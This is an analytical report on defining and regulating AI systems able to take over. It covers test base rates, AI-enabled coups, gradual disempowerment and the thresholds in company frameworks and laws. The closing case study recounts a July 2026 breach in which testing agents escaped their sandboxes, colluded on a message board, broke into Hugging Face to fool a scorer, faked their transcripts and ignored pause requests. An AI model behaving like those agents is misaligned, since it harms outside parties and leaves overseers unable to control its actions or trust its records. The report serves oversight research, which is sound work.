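If the agency requires all three factors, it will have very few false alarms, but it will learn about each system very late. C joins the list only when someone connects its server. By then the only remedy is to stop it, and a system that can take over may be able to prevent that. The agency could use this definition to decide when to declare an emergency, but it would identify systems too late to avoid one.

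### What a passed test is worth

An agency could try to reduce the false alarms by testing whether its capable systems are inclined to take over and excluding from the class any that pass. Whether this is wise depends partly on the base rate, the share of capable systems that have this inclination.

Take the 100 capable systems, of which five are inclined. As an illustration, suppose a test catches 60 per cent of inclined systems and wrongly flags 10 per cent of harmless ones. On average it gives these results:

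| | Inclined | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3 | 9.5 | 12.5 |
| Passed | 2 | 85.5 | 87.5 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A system that passes still has a 2.3 per cent chance of being inclined (2 / 87.5), about half the 5 per cent chance before the test. That reduction is useful but far from proof of safety. Three-quarters of the flagged systems are harmless.

Security agencies have the same problem when they look for spies. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review of lie detectors for the US government, gives an example of 10,000 employees, ten of them spies, who take a test more accurate than any real polygraph. If examiners set the test to catch eight of the spies, 1,598 loyal employees also fail. If they set it to accuse only 39 loyal employees, eight of the ten spies pass. The council found that the base rate of spies affects this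 trade-off far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold for failing. It also warned that passed tests can create a false sense of security and lead people to relax other precautions.

The same test is therefore more informative when investigators already have a reason for suspicion. If an agent has just leaked a password and they see a 50 per cent chance that it is inclined to seize control, a flag from the test in our example would raise their estimate to 86 per cent. A pass would lower it only to 31 per cent, so they would be unwise to restore the agent's access on that basis.

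Repeating the test helps if the two results are independent, but not if inclined systems pass because they recognise the test. With independent results, an average of 0.8 of the five inclined systems would pass both times, along with about 77 harmless ones, and the chance that a system with two passes was inclined would fall from 2.3 to 1 per cent. If the two inclined systems that passed did so because they recognised the test, however, they will recognise it again and pass again. If the test also wrongly flags another 10 per cent of the harmless systems that passed, the chance that a system with two passes is inclined will rise from 2.3 to 2.5 per cent. Running the test a thousand times wouldn't help, because both inclined systems would pass every time.

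A different kind of test would help more, especially one that the systems can't recognise in the same way. The National Research Council points out that doctors often follow a rough screening test with a more accurate one, but it found no such follow-up for the polygraph. AI evaluators have some options that examiners of people lack, such as inspecting a model's internal workings, but they would still have to show that the second test catches what the first one misses.

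The example also shows when an agency should prefer to judge by capability alone. If it restricts all 100 capable systems, it has 95 false alarms and no misses. If it restricts only those that the test flags, it has 9.5 false alarms and two misses. Restricting all of them avoids the two misses but adds 85.5 false alarms, so it is better if one miss does more than about 43 times as much harm as one false alarm. The harm from a miss is the harm of a takeover multiplied by the chance that the missed system carries one out. Many people would put that harm well above 43 times the harm of needlessly restricting a useful product, but someone who thought a successful takeover almost impossible might not.

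### People who take power with AI that obeys them

So far this report has considered takeovers by an AI system itself, but a president or chief executive might instead seize power using AI systems that do what they are told. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study by the research organisation Forethought, argues that this could happen even in an established democracy. Anyone who stages a coup today needs soldiers and officials, who may refuse to help, but one person might be able to do it without them if AI systems took over their work.

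Forethought describes three ways this could come about, all of which require AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025.

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** An army might buy robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state, with no rule about which comes first.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company could order the company's AI workforce to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to their successors, some of which might end up in the army.
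- **Exclusive access.** A few people could keep the best AI for hacking, weapons design and political strategy to themselves. They could also tell a loyal model to do badly on evaluations, so that nobody else would know how capable it was.

*AI Integrity* (2026) similarly warns that executives may face unprecedented temptation to instil secret loyalties when AI makes a sudden leap in capability.

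All three definitions handle these cases badly. Suppose System D obeys the head of state and has no inclination of its own to take over. An assessor who judges by inclination will leave it out of the class until the head of state orders a coup. Alignment won't solve the problem if it means obedience to whoever is in charge, since that is what the coup leader wants. An assessor who judges by opportunity will include D, but the person with the authority to restrict its access may be the one planning the coup. Judging by capability works better, but the threshold may be too high, because a system that couldn't take over by itself might be enough for a president who already has an office, a budget and people used to following orders.

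Some of Forethought's proposed remedies limit what people can do. For example, it recommends that governments buy military AI from several suppliers and that no single person be able to direct enough of it to stage a coup. It also recommends that developers train models to refuse to help with coups, audit them for secret loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several independent parties. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections while seizing power, though removing others would require more than one person's consent.

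Defenders of a narrow definition, such as Bales, would exclude such coups. One reason to separate them from AI takeovers is that a human ruler can be a threat because an AI system obeys, whereas the usual worry about takeover is that the system will disobey. A remedy for one problem may worsen the other, which a single label could hide.

But the distinction is hard to draw in practice. To an evaluator, a secretly loyal model may look just like a misaligned one until the person it serves gives an order. One kind of takeover can also follow the other, as when, in a scenario Forethought describes, a coup succeeds with the help of AI systems that were only pretending to be loyal and later take power for themselves. *AI-enabled coups: a small group could use AI to seize power*, the Forethought researchers' online introduction to the study, argues that the two kinds of takeover have similar threat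 models and that many of the same precautions help against both, including alignment audits and monitoring. An assessor can keep the narrow definition and still add a line to the report on who can command the system and whether anyone could stop them.

### Losing power without any attempt

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government, even if no human or AI tries to seize power. States need their citizens' work and taxes, which gives them a reason to listen to them. A state that lived mainly on taxes from AI profits would have much less reason to do so. AI might also give states more influence over culture and make it harder for people to organise against the change. Kulveit and colleagues think that aligning each AI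 system with its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

None of the definitions covers the case where people become unable to govern without AI. For example, 1,000 AI advisers might draft decisions for ministries and companies. None is inclined to take over, none could do so alone, and each has access only to its own office. An assessor would correctly clear all 1,000, even as the people they advise forget how to govern without them. It would make no sense to ask how likely an attempt is to succeed, because there would be no attempt.

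*Signals in the Noise* (2026) observes that the early literature mostly treated loss of control as something that happens when a capable system crosses a threshold, and that slow, chronic forms don't fit this description. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem" because it may be hard to identify exactly when people lost it.

*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an online essay, gives the most detailed reply in favour of a narrow definition. It argues that convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misaligned AI or end with a small group of humans in charge, so they belong under threats that people already study. Humans who lost their wages would still own companies and land, or could tax what AI systems earned. As long as they had the money, they would decide which films and ideas sold. The essay also argues that the few dozen people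 who run the leading countries and AI companies would be unlikely to let themselves lose power if aligned AI advisers told them truthfully where things were heading. It roughly estimates that scenarios in which every human loses power despite aligned AI are a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. It adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond.

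In an online discussion, *The risk of gradual disempowerment from AI*, one of Kulveit's co-authors answered that even people with fully aligned AI representatives might fail to solve problems that require cooperation. If several small states in an arms race all had brilliant AI diplomats, the diplomats might negotiate peace, or they might race to make threats that nobody could withdraw. The co-author wasn't certain which would happen, and thought it depended on whether cooperation gets easier or harder as everyone becomes smarter.

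*Thoughts on gradual disempowerment* also tries to build the strongest case for the other side, which its author found more convincing than expected. In it, about 20 leading AI companies compete across several countries. People who hand more decisions to AI get ahead of those who don't. They adopt beliefs that justify doing so and buy AI systems that don't bother them with warnings. The AI systems are somewhat misaligned but don't seek power, so an assessor looking for an inclination to seize control would find none.

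Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises gradual scenarios for a different reason, arguing that they include the feedback that speeds up the decline but leave out the feedback that would slow it, such as organised resistance. He has good historical grounds to doubt that societies would become powerless without resisting. His argument makes a smooth decline less likely, but it doesn't show that the resistance would succeed. He also expects that anticipation of powerful AI could by itself cause serious social conflict, which nobody would predict from testing an AI system.

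A definition could be broad enough to cover all this. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) defines control in terms of setting and achieving goals, and concludes that people can lose some control to AI far below superintelligence and that this has been possible for a long time. But a class based on this definition would include many ordinary products. Stix and colleagues warn that vague definitions encourage people to "cry wolf" over minor events, which could make others sceptical of serious ones.

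The narrow definition seems right for deciding which AI systems could take over if they chose, because gradual disempowerment is a condition of a society and there may be no particular system to identify. Anyone worried about gradual disempowerment would do better to track how many important decisions people still make themselves, and whether people could take back the others.

### Groups in which no system qualifies

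The agency's four systems might also work together. None of them has all three factors, but four of the six possible pairs do: A and B, B and C, B and D, and C and D. For example, B has the inclination and the access to take over but lacks the skill, so it might ask A for help.

B would need a way to send A a request, but A runs on a machine with no network connection. C is sealed off too. That makes B and D the most worrying pair, if B can send messages to D. D has no intent to take over, but it might carry out a request that looked like a normal job from a trusted partner. B is a weak model, though, and might not be able to ask for the right things, in which case the pair would have all the necessary factors but fail to combine them.

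Defenders of a narrow definition can reasonably answer this problem by judging the group as a unit, but in practice there are too many groups to check. Twenty systems can form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. An assessor could reduce the number by looking only at systems that can exchange messages, run on the same computers or share a model, but she would have to repeat the work when those connections changed. If the payments company gave B a tool for hiring outside AI agents, she would need to assess B again with every agent it could hire, even though B itself and the agents had not changed.

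## Where companies and laws draw the line

AI companies and legislators have to settle on a definition because they must say when a developer's duties begin. Most of them base this on capability or on the computing power used in training. Inclination and access usually matter later, when a company decides whether its precautions are good enough.

An invented case makes the rules easier to compare. A large developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and never sells it. The developer's staff use it to write code, start training runs and maintain internal servers, most of which it can reach. It can break into reasonably well-defended networks without help and get around simple monitoring. Testers have found no sign that it would try to seize control. Each company's rules are applied as if this developer had adopted them.

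### Thresholds of capability and of risk

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, for example "it can break into a well-defended network unaided". A risk threshold sets how much expected harm is acceptable, for example "it adds no more than a one in a million chance per year of a disaster that kills thousands". Evaluators can test capabilities in a laboratory. To apply a risk threshold, they also have to estimate whether the model or its users would attempt the harm, what access they would have, and how well others would respond.

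Risk thresholds are closer than capability thresholds to what people care about. If two models hack equally well but only one has a network connection, they fall on the same side of a capability threshold, although one is much more dangerous. But a risk threshold depends on the accuracy of the estimate behind it. In the earlier example of a model that might be able to hide its actions, two ways of combining the same probabilities gave results that differed by a factor of five. A company that wanted to release a model could get it under a risk threshold by changing one assumption, but would find it harder to dispute a test score.

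In practice companies mix the two. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google starts from a severe harm, works out the main ways a model could cause it, and defines a "Critical Capability Level" as the minimum set of capabilities the model would need. When a model reaches that level, Google applies precautions and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Google therefore judges risk twice, when it sets the level and after a model reaches it. It gives no figure for "acceptable" and says its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

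### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses harms that kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A model with "High" capability makes existing routes to such harm significantly more dangerous, and OpenAI must have sufficient safeguards before deploying it. A model with "Critical" capability could open a new kind of route, and needs safeguards during development.

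A model's inclinations play almost no part in deciding whether it has crossed a threshold. OpenAI tests a version that hardly ever refuses, so that refusals don't lower the score, and treats the result as a minimum estimate of the model's capability.

The in-house model has High capability in cybersecurity, which includes automating whole attacks "against reasonably hardened targets". OpenAI's rules cover important agents it deploys only internally, and at the High level they require safeguards against misalignment for large-scale internal use. OpenAI reasons that a model that can hack and work alone for long periods might disable the sandboxes and monitoring the company relies on to track every other risk.

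If the model were good at AI research instead of hacking, the requirements would be less clear. It would reach the High level for self-improvement if it helped as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. The only safeguard listed for that level is security, which mainly stops people from stealing the weights. A separate list of "Research Categories" partly fills this gap. It covers areas that worry OpenAI but don't yet trigger requirements on their own, such as long-range autonomy and self-replication. OpenAI proposes to require a report on safeguards against misalignment for any model that is High in any of the three main areas and can carry out long attacks without human direction.

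Two of the Research Categories, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, refer to "ability and propensity", so they cover what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. But OpenAI's proposed response to a model that undermines safeguards applies only if the model already has High or Critical capability in another area, so a weaker model that kept trying to switch off its monitor would not trigger it.

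Inclination and opportunity matter more when OpenAI decides whether its safeguards are sufficient. It lists five claims that a company might make about a possibly misaligned model:

- It can't carry out the harmful task on its own.
- It has good values and applies them in new situations.
- It reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm.
- People and other AI systems would detect and stop the harm.
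- It lacks the access or permissions to cause it.

The in-house model is capable and has broad access, so its developer has to rely on claims about good values, obedience or oversight. Evidence of good values and obedience comes largely from tests that the model may recognise as tests, and oversight depends on monitoring that a model skilled at hacking might disable.

### A revision that is still unfinished

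On 18 August 2026 OpenAI reported preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI must halt further development of such a model until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a partial halt. The company stopped reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and kept its largest planned run on hold. Many Astra workloads stayed paused until engineers could move them to more secure environments, while those that met the new requirements continued. Whether this satisfied the rule depends on whether the new requirements met a Critical standard, which OpenAI judged for itself.

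OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It announced the revision only after it suspected that a model had reached it. OpenAI appears not to have published a revised text by early December, so the 2025 version remains the formal rule.

The August measures show how the trigger is changing. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model. For Astra, it requires monitoring whenever the model uses tools. These rules depend on both capability and opportunity, so they don't cover a strong model without tools or a weak model with them.

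OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. That would move the line to before anyone has measured what the finished model can do. OpenAI treats full safety cases, like those in aviation or nuclear power, as a goal, and was still writing a framework to codify the practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out different precautions for three stages: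 sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal deployment, and protection against both misuse and misalignment for external deployment. The in-house model would be at the second stage for its whole life.

### Google's threshold for stealth

One of Google's thresholds comes closer to the question of takeover. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework*, from September 2025, included an exploratory approach to "instrumental reasoning", the ability to work out means to an end. Google aimed to detect when a model could undermine human control if nobody took extra precautions. It offered its levels of instrumental reasoning only as an illustration and set no criteria for accepting the risk.

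Version 3.1, released in April 2026, replaced them with a single "Tracked Capability Level" called Stealth and Situational Awareness. It was still the newest edition in late September (Rijo, 2026, *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*). A model reaches this level if it can learn enough about its deployment setting and get around basic oversight well enough that, without further precautions, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".

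The test is cautious because the words "cannot rule out" mean that doubt is enough to trigger it. Once a model reaches the level, Google periodically assesses it and may consider its capabilities, its propensities and the company's defences. Google may accept the risk if the defences are good enough, or if it considers the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" needed to cause significant harm.

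That second exemption is the weak point, because it relies on evidence about what a model is inclined to do, and Cohen and colleagues thought such evidence was least trustworthy for this kind of model. The exemption would be safer if it required evidence that a model couldn't produce just by behaving well in a test, such as findings from an inspection of its internal workings.

Google's rules for internal use also depend on the danger. For cyber misuse, it requires deployment safeguards only when it releases a model outside the company. Its cyber threshold would therefore require little for the in-house model beyond protecting the weights. The stealth threshold covers "high-risk internal deployments", which would presumably include deploying a model that can reach most of a company's servers.

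Google's framework has two higher levels for AI research. A model reaches the first if it "has been used to accelerate AI development" substantially beyond historical rates. This capability threshold is unusual because it depends on how people have used the model, so an identical model that nobody had used would not meet it. A model reaches the second if it can fully automate the work of any Google team improving AI, at roughly the same cost. Google recommends stricter security for each level, partly to prevent a model from copying itself out of the company.

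### When a rival is less careful

Both companies may relax some precautions if a competitor's model is just as dangerous and less well protected. This makes some sense for misuse, because a criminal who can already use the competitor's model gains little from a second one. The argument doesn't apply to takeover, because a company's misaligned model is no less likely to seize control if a competitor has released one too.

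Google seems to recognise the difference. Its list of considerations before deploying a model that people might misuse includes the safeguards on comparable public models. The matching list for misalignment replaces this with the model's own propensity. OpenAI's clause covers all three of its main areas and doesn't separate misuse from misalignment. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and OpenAI must announce it and remain more protective than the rival.

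### Starting from access

In version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the threat of sabotage concerns AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access. The in-house model fits this description closely, and its developer could confirm most of the fit from account settings and staff habits, without running capability tests.

A threshold for reliance on a model is harder to define than one for access. An administrator grants access on a particular day, but a company comes to depend on a model gradually, and its staff may notice only when they try to work without it. A company could test its reliance by switching the model off for a week and seeing which work stops.

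The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a safety organisation, analyse risk by the deployment environment, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. These correspond roughly to opportunity, inclination and capability, though the source of a threat can also be a person who misuses the model. An assessor using this scheme would have to describe the in-house model's access from the start, instead of waiting until the company chose its safeguards.

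### Why laws count training compute

Legislators need a criterion that regulators can check, and they have mostly chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities, and so poses "systemic risk", if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's SB 53 sets the threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶.

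A common rule of thumb gives the scale:

> training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are a model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European line. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is over the line.

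Training compute is a useful stand-in for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. A developer can estimate it before training begins, and a regulator can compare the estimate with the company's purchases of chips and electricity. It doesn't depend on an evaluator's skill, and a model can't lower it by deliberately underperforming on tests.

Training compute is also an incomplete measure of risk. As developers find more efficient methods, they can reach the same capability with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a capability that took 4 × 10²⁵ operations today would take 10²⁵ in two years, and after that a developer could build it below the European threshold. Training compute also leaves out improvements made after the initial training, such as better tools or longer thinking time. The figure is the same whether one copy of the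 model is running or a million, and it doesn't measure what the model is inclined to do or what it can access.

Compute is therefore better for deciding which models need a closer look than for deciding which are dangerous. The European rule allows for this by creating a presumption that the provider can contest and by letting the European Commission designate a model below the threshold.

### A proposal to measure prediction instead

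On 1 December OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed common limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. They want developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of thresholds, which they would base on perplexity, along with other evaluations.

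Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave probability pᵢ to the i-th token that actually came next, then over N tokens

> perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ)

A model that gave every correct token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. A better predictor has a lower score, and a perfect one would score 1.

Unlike compute, perplexity measures the model itself, so a more efficient training method would show up in the score. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that laboratories' scores are hard to compare and that the measure doesn't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published scores, because they come from the company's internal code.

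Altman and Brockman argue for limiting capability itself, because even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. Showing that a model is aligned therefore wouldn't be enough to approve it. They propose that the first threshold focus on whether people can still monitor what models do, which OpenAI finds harder as models improve. The proposal is not currently binding on anyone, and InfoCom notes that it leaves open how the limits would be enforced and what part governments would play.

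### Loss of control in law

Once a model exceeds the compute threshold, the laws also apply criteria other than compute. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to comply with SB 53 and with the European Code of Practice, which gives providers a way to meet their duties under the AI Act. The framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of property damage in a single incident. These thresholds are far below those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which start at thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

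OpenAI follows the laws in counting a model "evading the controls of a model developer or user" as loss of control. It also counts autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. Both descriptions cover what the model does, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove that the model had a hidden goal. But a scale that measures deaths and damage, like Stix and colleagues', could miss a bloodless takeover.

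The Code of Practice lists a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances as factors for providers to consider when they assess loss of control. These correspond to capability, intent and opportunity. However, the Code covers only models under the AI Act, whose duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. The duties probably don't apply to a model that its developer keeps in-house, regardless of its capabilities or affordances.

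SB 53 covers more of what happens inside the company. OpenAI applies its legal framework to externally deployed models and "in some cases" to internal ones, where the risk is that a model will circumvent oversight, which is the main worry about the in-house model. The law leaves much of the detail to the developer, which must publish how it manages catastrophic risks.

OpenAI grades loss of control in three tiers. At Tier 1, a model completes complex tasks less well than expert humans and deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted scenarios. At Tier 2, it matches an expert on long projects and can reliably evade detection, even when people monitor its written reasoning. At Tier 3, it surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for long periods, and is stealthy enough that monitoring can't rule out evasion. One example of Tier 3 is a model that can acquire resources and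 expand "against active countermeasures". This example resembles a test of whether a system could take over if it tried, because it assumes that people are resisting, but a model could meet the description without being able to defeat a government. OpenAI also calls the tiers exploratory, except for the risks of AI self-improvement.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so in December 2026 it imposes no duties on anyone.

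### The in-house model under each rule

| Rule | Main trigger | Does it catch the in-house model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* | capability | yes, through the High level for cybersecurity |
| OpenAI's monitoring rules of August 2026 | capability and access to tools | yes, if it is at least as capable as Astra; otherwise only in training and tests |
| Google's stealth threshold | capability | yes, but Google may accept the risk on evidence of inclination |
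| Google's cyber threshold | capability | only to protect the weights |
| Anthropic's sabotage threat model | opportunity and reliance | yes |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | all three factors | yes, for a developer that chooses to use it |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | compute, then all three factors | probably not, unless the company puts it on the market |
| California's SB 53 | compute, then risk of catastrophe | yes, for the risk of circumventing oversight |
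| New York's RAISE Act | not yet in effect | no |
| OpenAI's December proposal | capability | not a rule |

If the company trained a replacement with the same abilities by a more efficient method, using 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the new model would fall below California's threshold, but the companies' own rules would still cover it.

Next, suppose an administrator lets the model approve its own changes to the monitoring software, while its capability and compute stay the same. OpenAI's rules can require a new assessment after a significant change in deployment conditions. Google repeats its full capability assessment when a new version has meaningful new abilities, so extra access alone wouldn't prompt one. Google should notice the change in its periodic review of a model above the stealth threshold, but perhaps only months later.

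Finally, suppose that staff catch the model deleting a log to hide a mistake. The developer would find it much harder to argue that the model had good values, and under OpenAI's or Google's rules the developer would have reason to review its safeguards. But if a weaker model, below all the capability thresholds, did the same thing, the incident alone would not put it over any of them.

A rule that applies to an in-house model does not necessarily stop the company from using it. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, the company's leadership can reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Google also leaves the decision to its own governance bodies. So the people who decide whether the precautions are adequate work for the company that wants to use the model, and an in-house model has no outside customers who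 might notice a mistake.

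## Applying the definitions to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026

In July 2026 an in-house OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Hugging Face shut the intruder out a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI and independent researchers have since published detailed accounts, so an assessor can practise judging capability, intent and opportunity on a real event.

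### What happened

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could attack software. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent has to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a hidden piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers that OpenAI meant to keep off the internet. They got out through an internal server that let them install software packages.

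OpenAI gives the main dates in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and in a shorter summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training runs start to leave notes for one another on the package server, and some reach the internet. An OpenAI team notices part of this late in the month. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert. On-call staff trace it to an ExploitGym run and advise that nobody needs to stop the run. |
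| 4–7 July | The agents' traffic knocks out the package server. OpenAI finds that agents had gained administrator control of it, rebuilds it and resumes testing. |
| 8 July | Agents find new ways to leave notes and reach the internet. |
| 10 July | An agent finds Hugging Face login credentials exposed on the public internet and shares them. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face and spread through its systems until the company cuts them off. |
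| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who was behind it. |
| 19–20 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads its staff to the agents. They stop the tests and find the link to Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. |

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) focuses on the week from 7 to 13 July. Two of the investigators work at METR and one at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Roughly 95 per cent of the attackers were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.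 The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What the agents were after

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test, but they already had the answers. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to compute the flag for any task. They had also read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts for the specified weakness. Many of them could not use that weakness, because an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs cannot be broken into that way.

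OpenAI's scorer did not read transcripts at all. The agents could have earned a perfect score by handing in the flags they had.

### Judged by capability

The agents showed that they could find previously unknown weaknesses, combine them, and get deep into another company's working systems. They could also organise themselves. One agent passed its notes to a newcomer with a much larger budget for its run, and the newcomer then sent out hundreds of assignments. Some agents volunteered for experiments that were likely to ruin their own runs but would give the others useful information. Wijk and colleagues think that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached some of the group's milestones alone. The unit to judge is therefore the group, because a test of one copy would have understated what the group could do.

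The group was also sometimes inept. It spent days trying to defeat a check that did not exist, and found no general way to do so during the period the investigators studied. Agents blocked one another's work and ignored requests to pause.

The breach does not come close to meeting Greenblatt's test, which a system meets only when a few months of plausible intervention would no longer prevent a takeover. Hugging Face ended the breach of its own systems by cutting off access. OpenAI began to contain the agents within about a day of the alert on 19 July, and by 25 July it had stopped all use of the research model. No government had to act, and the agents held no lasting power over anyone.

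It is hard to say how far short they fell, though, because nobody had to fight them at full strength. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including all 11 of the attack's main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment, so Hugging Face had to lock out only the rest. The investigators don't know why the agents stopped, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs.

The agents were also trying to deceive a scorer, not the people who might shut them down, so the trail they left is weak evidence that they could not have hidden it. The breach establishes a minimum for their skill at hacking and working together, but it provides very little evidence about whether they could survive a determined effort to remove them.

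### Judged by inclination

According to the published evidence, the agents pursued a score rather than power. Nothing in it suggests that they wanted to govern people or outlast human control, so a definition that requires an inclination to take over would exclude them.

The agents still gathered a good deal of power along the way. According to OpenAI, some stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to look for access, credentials and information that might be useful to what they called the "collective". This is power-seeking as *SysAdmin* uses the term, even though no agent needed an explicit goal of gaining power. An agent with a modest goal may still find extensive access useful for reaching it.

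The agents also recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90 per cent soon joined in. One hesitated because its instructions did not cover outside companies, then carried on when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused, including one that called the attack "clearly unethical".

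These figures suggest that few agents would start such an attack but most would join one already under way. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents. If it launched 20,000, only 3.5 per cent of them attacked Hugging Face, compared with over 90 per cent of those already on the board. The higher figure is the relevant one wherever agents can talk to each other. AISI's continuation tests, which place a model in the middle of sabotage that has already begun, are meant to measure the same weakness in a single agent.

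At least 20 per cent of the agents in the investigators' dataset showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7 per cent made a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. In the cases Wijk and colleagues saw, the agents were trying to fool the scorer, and the fakes were small tests that were easy to spot. But a person reading those transcripts would have seen the same false record as the scorer.

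The finding about motives also has weaknesses. The transcripts were far too long for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They noticed that these agents often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, which may have made the motives look more innocent. Their agreement with OpenAI also did not cover whether the agents under investigation would have done something worse in other circumstances, which matters a great deal for judging whether they might attempt a takeover.

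### Judged by opportunity

Suppose an assessor had listed the agents' access in June. She would have written that they had no internet access and could install software from the package server, as OpenAI intended. But she would have missed the further access the agents could obtain through that server. It could reach the internet, the agents shared a login to it, and it was not designed to hide one user's activity from another.

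OpenAI had also switched off the filters that block dangerous cyber work for these tests, because it wanted to measure what the models could do without them. It did not monitor the models' written reasoning during the tests, though it did in much of its other work. Some agents had enough budget to run for days, and many faced a task they could not complete. OpenAI found that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from those 198.

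OpenAI had several chances to intervene but, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it missed or failed to act on signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also found that the model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the software and instructions ordinarily used in ChatGPT. Both results come from the company under scrutiny, which by then knew what to look for. The second result also shows how hard it is to separate the factors, because instructions change what a model tends to do with its access without reducing that access.

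An assessor who judges by opportunity would conclude that the setting gave the agents a route into parts of two companies, but no route to lasting power over a government, an army or a bank. She could still call the breach a loss of control under the UN panel's wording, because from 8 to 19 July OpenAI could hardly constrain or stop agents that it did not know were at large.

### An alignment failure or a security failure

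Many AI safety researchers see the breach mainly as a failure of alignment, a judgement based on inclination. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, gave her personal view in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026). Six months earlier, a typical publicly known case of reward hacking involved one agent editing a test or opening an answer file. Compared with such cases, she wrote, the breach felt "more than 50% of the way" to a full takeover. She was referring to the number of agents, how well they cooperated, how ambitious their aims were and how willing they were to deceive.

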